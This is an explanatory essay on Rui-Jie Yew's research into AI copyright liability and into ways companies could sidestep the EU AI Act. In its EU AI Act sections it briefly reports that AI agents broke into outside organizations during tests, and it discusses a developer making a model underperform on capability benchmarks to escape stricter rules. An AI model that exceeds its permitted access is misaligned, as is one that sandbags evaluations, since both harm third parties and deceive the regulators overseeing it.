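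But Chhabria also thought that AI could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copied a particular book. Meta won largely because the authors who sued had little evidence of this. Under his approach, Company A's fair use defense would depend partly on what Company B and others sell, which would partly close the loophole. Alsup rejected the market-flooding argument and compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write. The Mass Law Blog objects that judges would have to settle disputes between experts over how many outputs, how similar and over what period would count as harm.

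Another ruling suggests that dividing the work between companies doesn't always help a copyright defense. A contractor wrote training material for Ross Intelligence's legal search engine using summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Ross's product didn't show those summaries to users. In February 2025 a court found that Ross had infringed and rejected its fair use defense, mainly because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. Under the theory in the 2023 paper, both using a contractor and the type of output should have helped Ross. The law professor Lee (2025) noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Ross had appealed.

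The US Copyright Office took a middle position in a draft report in May 2025. It said that training a general model will often be transformative, but to a degree that depends on what the model does and how companies deploy it. It also said that copying a model's weights could infringe if they contain memorized works, even when the copier had no part in training, which could expose Company B to liability. The Office also endorsed Chhabria's theory of market harm and counted lost licensing fees as harm in some cases. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training* objects that fees for a fair use shouldn't count as a loss, and that counting them would give large media companies more power.

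In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, Lee argues that training is a fair use because its purpose is to develop new AI, but that outputs must be analyzed separately, use by use. This seems the simplest answer to the Grande example. Company A's training could be lawful, and the near copy of her song could still infringe. However, this approach would leave her with nothing for the other ways her catalogue improved the model.

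The largest payment so far was over acquiring training data, which comes before both pre-training and fine-tuning. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle claims over pirated books, and a judge has given final approval, according to ZURB's *The AI Legal Bill Is Coming Due*. Authors get about $3,000 per book, roughly four times the legal minimum for an infringed work. The music example leaves open how Company A got Grande's catalogue. If it bought the albums, *Bartz* suggests it might owe her nothing more for the training.

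### What Cox changed

In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. The Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability but upheld contributory liability, as the Mass Law Blog explains, and Cox appealed. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, meaning it either encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

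*Cox* makes Company A safer than it was when Yew wrote. Knowing that some customers will produce near copies of hits is no longer enough to make Company A contributorily liable, as long as it doesn't promote that use and its model has many other uses. The ruling also makes it harder for Concord, a music publisher, to win its suit against Anthropic. Concord's amended indirect infringement claim had survived a motion to dismiss, according to McKool Smith, but Concord would now have to show intent to establish contributory liability. *Cox* didn't change vicarious liability, so companies that host their models and charge for them face more risk than companies that release them and have no further involvement.

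### Duties of care toward authors

Yew and Hadfield-Menell propose that developers of general-purpose models should owe authors a duty of care. Developers should monitor their training, including which parts of an author's expression a model might capture, and evaluate how people could use the model in ways that hurt authors' markets. For Company A, this might mean keeping a list of the songs in its dataset and testing whether the model finishes famous ones when given their opening bars. Public-interest researchers would face lower standards than commercial developers.

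They suggest that courts could develop these duties through either secondary liability or fair use. After *Cox*, secondary liability seems poorly suited to them, because a company that merely fails to check has not intended any infringement. Fair use is more promising because the company has to prove this defense, and a court could refuse it to a company that never tested its model. This would work much like the penalty default in the 2022 disclosure paper, since a company could lose the defense by staying ignorant.

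Courts have already noted some evidence of this kind. Alsup mentioned that Anthropic had put filters between Claude and its users, and in *Kadrey* an expert trying to extract the authors' books from Llama got no more than 50 words from any of them. But companies have reasons not to look for such evidence if they have no duty to. Yew and Hadfield-Menell warn that a developer could have third parties collect and label its data, partly to limit the incriminating information it holds.

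They also think copyright is the wrong tool for some of the harm. It protects expression, so it may offer nothing to people whose works help build an autocomplete tool or an image classifier. They add that lawsuits proceed one case at a time, and suggest that competition law might do better. They still want to get copyright right because it was among the first laws used against generative AI in the United States.

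### Measuring imitation and influence

A duty to evaluate models requires something to measure. In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023), Casper, Guo and colleagues, including Yew and Hadfield-Menell, tested what a model can imitate rather than what it was trained on. They asked Stable Diffusion for "Artwork from" each of 70 living digital artists. They then had CLIP, a model that matches images with text, choose among the 70 names and three generic labels. CLIP picked the right artist 81.0% of the time. With 70 random names instead, it was right 8.6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

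In a second test, they compared one real picture by each artist with Stable Diffusion's imitations. For 63 of the 70 artists, the picture was significantly closer to imitations of that artist than to imitations of the others. But when they assigned the real pictures to artists at random, the test still found a match for 16 of the 70. A strict test would almost never match randomly assigned pictures, so this one is too lenient, although 63 is still far more than 16.

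The results show that the model had learned to associate names with styles. The first test may exaggerate this, because it uses CLIP, which Stable Diffusion also relies on to interpret prompts. The bigger problem is that copyright doesn't protect a style, so a model could score 100% here without copying any picture. Casper and colleagues say they don't want to automate findings of infringement, and the test seems more useful as evidence of market harm.

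Dai, Yew and Gifford, in *Where did you learn that?* (2023), tried to trace a generated image back to the training data. They trained a group of models on overlapping parts of a dataset and averaged their outputs. With four models, for example, six photographs can each be used to train a different pair. To see what one photograph contributed, the researchers leave out the two models trained on it and generate the image again from the same random starting point. Each of the other five photographs was used to train at least one of the two remaining models.

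*Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023), an earlier version of the work without Yew, tested the method on groups of models, the largest being 24 models trained on 202,599 photographs of faces. In a smaller test with handwritten digits, removing every example of a digit changed a generated image of that digit into a different one 93% of the time. Removing some other digit did so 43% of the time, perhaps because switching off models changes the output anyway. The method takes 10 to 50 times as much computing as ordinary training. Developers also have to plan for it from the start, so a court couldn't use it on an existing model built without it.

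Later results made tracing look less promising. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found that with enough training data, researchers can often remove any one image, or everything by any one creator, without affecting a given output. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they trained 24 groups of models on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, and individual examples mattered less as the datasets grew. In the same piece, Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann said courts would need other ways of assessing copying.

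Models trained on large datasets can still copy. If a dataset contains Grande's recording and ten covers by other singers, removing all of her work leaves the melody in the covers, and the model could still reproduce it. The finding is also about typical outputs, not the unusual ones people sue over. It is a more serious problem for schemes that would pay artists according to their influence on each image, since each artist's influence may be close to zero even though the model couldn't exist without them collectively.

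### Who owns what people make with AI

The third related paper, *Copyrighting Generative AI Co-Creations* (Huang, Yew and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), is about the user's rights. It examines how an artist who works with an image generator could show enough creative control to own the result. The paper won a best paper award at the design conference DIS (Polhemus, 2025, *Rui-Jie Yew, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, And Jeff Huang Receive A DIS Best Paper*).

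The US Copyright Office has often refused protection because users could not predict what an AI generator would produce. It withdrew protection from the Midjourney images in Kristina Kashtanova's comic *Zarya of the Dawn* for this reason. Jason Allen tried more than 600 prompts to make a prize-winning picture, and the Office treated his need for so many as evidence that he did not control the result.

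Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways a generator can be unpredictable. It can be random, giving different pictures for the same prompt, or it can surprise the artist, who may have asked only for "a cat". They propose that design software record every prompt, sketch and edit in order, along with how random the settings were and how specific the prompt was. It could also ask the artist to take over when the generator is about to make a largely random choice. They want regulators to offer a safe harbor to artists who work this way.

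The records would be useful, but the randomness setting is weak evidence of authorship. A generator with no randomness draws the same cat every time, even though the user hasn't decided what the cat looks like. The specificity of the prompt is stronger evidence, though an artist could find a picture by luck in one program and then describe it in detail in a second program that keeps the log.

The same log could help settle the Grande dispute by showing whether a user typed in most of the melody or asked for a song like hers. It could also be evidence against Company B, which gives the company a reason not to keep one.

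## Complying with the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose, 2025–2026

A company's duties under the EU AI Act depend on what it makes and its role, so it can sometimes reduce them by changing how it describes or organizes its work. *Red Teaming AI Policy*, which Yew led jointly with Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge, lists ways to do this.

The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications. These providers, who place a system on the market under their own name, must manage its risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers, who use such systems professionally, have lighter duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce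 any "systemic risk" those models pose.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before they were due to start. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in education, from December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review, and to high-risk AI built into other products from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation. The law did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026.

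### What counts as avoision

Every strategy in the paper had to pass the three tests for avoision: it had to be legal, conflict with the law's intent, and make economic sense. Yew and colleagues take the intent from the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. The aims stated there include protecting safety and fundamental rights, promoting innovation, and giving smaller companies a fair chance. With so many aims, the intent test is easy to pass, since almost anything that strengthens a large company conflicts with one of them.

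Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. They compare this with fines of up to €35m or 7% of global revenue, but that maximum is for prohibited practices such as social scoring. For general-purpose models the limit is €15m or 3%, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Breaches of the main high-risk duties carry the same maximum. Risking a €15m fine to save €400,000 makes financial sense only if the chance of the fine is below about 3%. Real fines may be much smaller, but a company relying on a legal argument that only might work could easily face expected fines larger than its savings.

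The strategies the paper describes are hypotheses. The Act was too new for much evidence of how companies were responding, so Yew and colleagues relied mostly on precedents from other fields, several of which went badly for the companies involved. Defendants in American patent cases who called money-making work "experimental" lost. Google argued that Illinois's biometric law didn't reach its remote servers, but a judge refused to dismiss the case. The paper also attributes to Chrysler a scheme of importing vehicles as passenger cars to avoid a tax on trucks, then removing the rear seats. The well-documented scheme of this kind was Ford's, and Ford paid $365m in 2024 to settle the government's claims.

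### A person between the AI and the user

Suppose a Canadian company makes software that marks school essays and wants to sell marking to schools in the Netherlands. Article 2 of the Act covers a provider outside the EU if it places its system on the EU market or if the system's output is used in the EU. The company could keep the software in Canada and have a Canadian teacher review each suggested mark before sending a final one to the school. It would then argue that only the teacher's decision, and not the system's output, had reached the Netherlands.

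Yew and colleagues warn that this might leave pupils no safer, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice. They describe a version in which simple software replaces the teacher. Several AI models label the speech, images and sound in a video, and a rule-based program outside the EU combines the labels into one tag. EU users receive only that tag.

Both versions look weak. To prevent circumvention, Recital 22 extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is "intended to be used in the Union". Its example is an EU organization that contracts work out to a company abroad that uses high-risk AI, which is close to what the Dutch schools would be doing. Recitals guide courts but don't bind them. Yew and colleagues respond that a human decision might no longer count as the AI's output. This argument is more convincing if the teacher reads and marks every essay, but then the company has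 to pay for that work and loses most of its saving. If the teacher only clicks "approve", a court could easily find that the schools are using the AI's output.

Yew and colleagues also suggest that a human reviewer might take software outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires some autonomy. This argument is weaker still, because the definition lists "recommendations" among a system's outputs, and Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which would be pointless if oversight took them out of the Act. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition, a system is autonomous enough if it generates its own output from inputs that a person supplies.

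A harder case arises when a company uses AI only while building a product. The company might have a model write a fixed list of keywords, which an ordinary search program then uses. The finished product infers nothing, but the list may still contain the model's mistakes.

### Commercial work labeled as research

Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Yew and colleagues note that this wording doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could use the exemption while publishing nothing useful, patent the results to keep competitors out, and let research datasets end up in its products. They compare this to Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from whaling rules.

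The essay company couldn't rely on the research exemption for long. Selling marks to schools is not solely research, and a product developed through research has to comply once it is on the market. For a high-risk system, that includes rules on the quality and origin of its training data, so some of the leaked datasets would come under scrutiny later. The exemption is more useful to a company that wants to use a model internally for years before selling anything.

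Another exemption, in Article 2(8), matters more in the first enforcement dispute. It covers research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organizations during tests, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The article adds that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

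The Commission disagrees, and told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that duties to control a model's systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that this raises difficult questions because the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market.

The exception for real-world testing doesn't settle the matter, because the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and these tests were supposed to stay inside one. The Commission has a good argument for models that a company has released or is preparing to release, and a weaker one for models the company never offers to anyone. A spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen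 (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, but recall, its strongest sanction, achieves nothing if the model was never on the market.

None of this shows that OpenAI or Anthropic called their work testing in order to escape the Act. Companies have to test models before release, and the exemption would create the same gap whatever their motives.

### Releases that are open in name

The Act also favors open-source AI because lawmakers expected others to build on open-source systems. Yew and colleagues describe "open-washing", in which a company claims this favorable treatment but withholds documentation, restricts the license, or releases a model that few others can afford to run. They point out that the Act doesn't define a free and open-source license.

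The benefit is limited. Article 2(12) doesn't exempt high-risk systems, so publishing its code wouldn't exempt the essay company. Developers of open general-purpose models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and models with systemic risk get no exemption. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also reduced some of the ambiguity by ruling out licenses that bar commercial use or exclude companies with too many users.

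A fully open model that is very expensive to run would still qualify. This is hard to call avoision, though, because universities and rival companies can study the model and make cheaper versions.

### Choosing a lighter category

In the paper's main example of changing category, a company could avoid the high-risk rules by presenting its educational product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. But the Act treats a model as a component and the product built on it as a system, so one company can have duties for both. Not all educational software is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the high-risk education category as AI that may determine access to education or the course of someone's career, such as exam scoring, so a tutoring chatbot might fall outside it anyway.

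The delay also reverses the incentive. Until December 2027, a company that develops its own model has more duties if it calls the model general-purpose than if it sells it only for marking exams.

Article 51 gives extra duties to general-purpose models with systemic risk. One test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities" according to benchmarks and other tools, and Yew and colleagues expect some developers to report only the benchmarks on which their models look unimpressive. They also say a developer might deliberately make a model underperform on tests, which they compare with Volkswagen's emissions cheating. This would likewise be evasion rather than avoision if it deceived a regulator. Choosing benchmarks selectively is a weak strategy because the Commission can classify a model on its own initiative, and the AI Office can now run its own evaluations.

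Article 51 also presumes high-impact capabilities when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴,

just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over. The two models would probably be about equally risky.

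Yew and colleagues suggest that developers could spread training across many devices and then say that they can't measure the total computing used. This excuse is weak, because they can estimate the total from just the model's size and the amount of training data. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is a more promising workaround. Recital 111 counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but it's unclear whether that includes training the large model. The Commission can still classify the small model as a systemic risk, but only if it notices the model.

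### Passing duties to the customer

The strategy most consistent with the Act's text is to describe a product's purpose narrowly. Suppose the essay company relabels its software as a writing assistant and tells customers not to use it for marking, but a school marks essays with it anyway. Under Article 25, the school has changed the software's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

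The original company would normally have to give the school technical information and help, but Article 25 removes that obligation if the company clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The same disclaimer therefore moves the duties to the school and makes them harder to carry out. Microsoft similarly tried to make schools responsible for pupils' data under the GDPR.

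The company can't do this while advertising the software to teachers as a marking tool, because the Act defines a product's intended purpose partly by its sales materials and public statements. It would have to give up some marketing, but it may not need much if teachers already know what the software can do.

Deployers have the opposite incentive, which is to avoid becoming providers. They take on a provider's duties if they make a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Yew and colleagues suggest that deployers might prompt a model instead of fine-tuning it so they can say they changed very little. They call this prompt-tuning, but they are describing ordinary written instructions. The term usually means training a small set of numbers that steer the model.

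The distinction has little basis in the Act. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Prompting grading software to favor a particular writing style might therefore count, while fine-tuning that the provider planned for may not. A prompt can also change a product's purpose without any technical change, as when a school instructs a general chatbot to grade exams.

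Companies can usually fine-tune a general-purpose model without taking on duties concerning the model itself. The July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies such a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For the model just under the threshold, a third is 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning all of that model's parameters on 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 50,000 times less.

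### Who checks the company's answer

Yew and colleagues recommend clarifying that the Act still covers AI when a company adds a human or simple software to it. They also want technical standards to specify what an open-source release must include, how to count operations in decentralized training, and which benchmarks are meaningful. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act.

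Standards can help with measurement, but they can't change who is exempt, because they only explain how to meet a duty. A company that says it has no duty doesn't need them. Commission guidelines have proved more useful on exemptions, and the Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss. Europe's standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards, which was one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

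In the same recommendations, Yew and her co-authors suggest that the EU might require independent third parties to assess risks, because companies now assess their own compliance, as the maker of exam-scoring software does. The Act relies on self-assessment because, according to Recital 125, outside certifiers don't yet have enough experience to do more. Yew and her colleagues also mention "audit-washing", in which a company gains credibility from a superficial audit, so they would not consider an outside audit sufficient in itself.

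An independent assessor would be most valuable before a company settles on its product's risk category. A provider can decide that its product isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow task, and an assessor who checks only high-risk systems would never see it. The 2026 amendments instead reduced the registration requirements for providers who make this decision, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. Outside checks are getting more attention for the most advanced models. In its first requests, the AI Office asked how providers allow independent external testing, Soares reports.

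More recently, in *Red Teaming the Law*, Yew and Demirchyan have started to model the drafting of rules as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This could help lawmakers look for loopholes before companies find them. But a zero-sum game cannot represent cases where using a loophole also benefits others. The 2025 paper acknowledges that loopholes sometimes lead to useful inventions, and a company that builds a smaller, cheaper model to stay under the threshold may benefit its customers too.

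### Automating compliance

Marino and Yew also worked on making honest compliance cheaper. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) cites a Commission estimate that reviewing the documents for one type of high-risk system takes one to two and a half days and costs €3,000 to €7,500. The work is harder when a product combines datasets and models from suppliers who may never have dealt with the product's maker.

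In their system, each party fills in a machine-readable card about the part it knows best. The essay company would describe its product, the dataset's supplier the data, and the model's developer the model. A program then applies the Act as a series of if-then rules. If the product card lists exam scoring as the purpose and the data card shows that nobody checked the data for bias, the program could predict a violation. The company could swap in another dataset and get a new prediction immediately.

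Marino and colleagues expect companies, regulators and third-party assessors to use the cards. They did not test the program's accuracy, and they leave checking the suppliers' answers to future work. A platform such as Hugging Face could run the tests itself and sign the results. Marino later led a project without Yew, *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which compares language models' compliance judgments with those of legal experts.

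A tool like this could also help companies with avoision. The essay company could change "exam scoring" to "writing assistance" on its card, run the program again and see which duties disappear. Marino and colleagues expect suppliers to try their products with different customers' cards and use the results in marketing. An assessor could guard against this by comparing the card with the company's advertisements and how its customers actually use the product.

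### "Sovereign" AI

Labels can also mislead governments that buy AI. In *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (2025), Yew, historian Kate Creasey and Venkatasubramanian criticize American companies that sell "sovereign" AI to countries that want to depend less on foreign technology. Nvidia sells chips and data centers under this label, and Amazon offers a European Sovereign Cloud. The article compares these deals with 19th-century colonial projects in which European companies built and ran other countries' railroads and ports.

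They argue that the buyer can end up with less control than the label suggests. The supplier may still be able to update the software remotely or switch it off. Nvidia also makes its own AI models, so it could benefit from language data that passes through the systems it sells. The article gives no evidence that Nvidia takes customers' data in this way, and a contract could forbid it. The concern about switching software off is stronger because it doesn't depend on the supplier acting secretly.

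*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) separates several meanings of "sovereignty". One is control over what crosses a country's borders, and another is preventing outsiders from interfering in its decisions. A cloud service that stores all its data in Germany might provide the first without the second if a company in Seattle can still shut it down.

The paper compares today's suppliers with the Western oil companies that held exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the 20th century. Yew and her co-authors acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because those companies came to obtain a resource and AI companies say they are providing one. They recommend tracing where a country's data goes and measuring how much technology the supplier transfers. A government buying a sovereign cloud could apply this by checking whether its own engineers could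 keep the service running after the supplier left.
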